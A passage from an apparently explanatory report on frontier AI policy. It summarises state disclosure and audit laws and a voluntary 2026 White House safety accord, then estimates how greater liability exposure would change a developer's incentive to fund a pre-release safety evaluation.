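The state laws mainly require disclosure or audits. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), though New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Under it, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

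Disclosure and audits can still change a developer's calculation if they make it easier for victims to sue or for customers to leave. If they raised the developer's share of the harm from 10% to 25%, the evaluation in the base example would be worth $21.5 million to the developer instead of $3.5 million, and the developer would pay the $10 million to run it. But the developer's own release threshold would still be only 71%.
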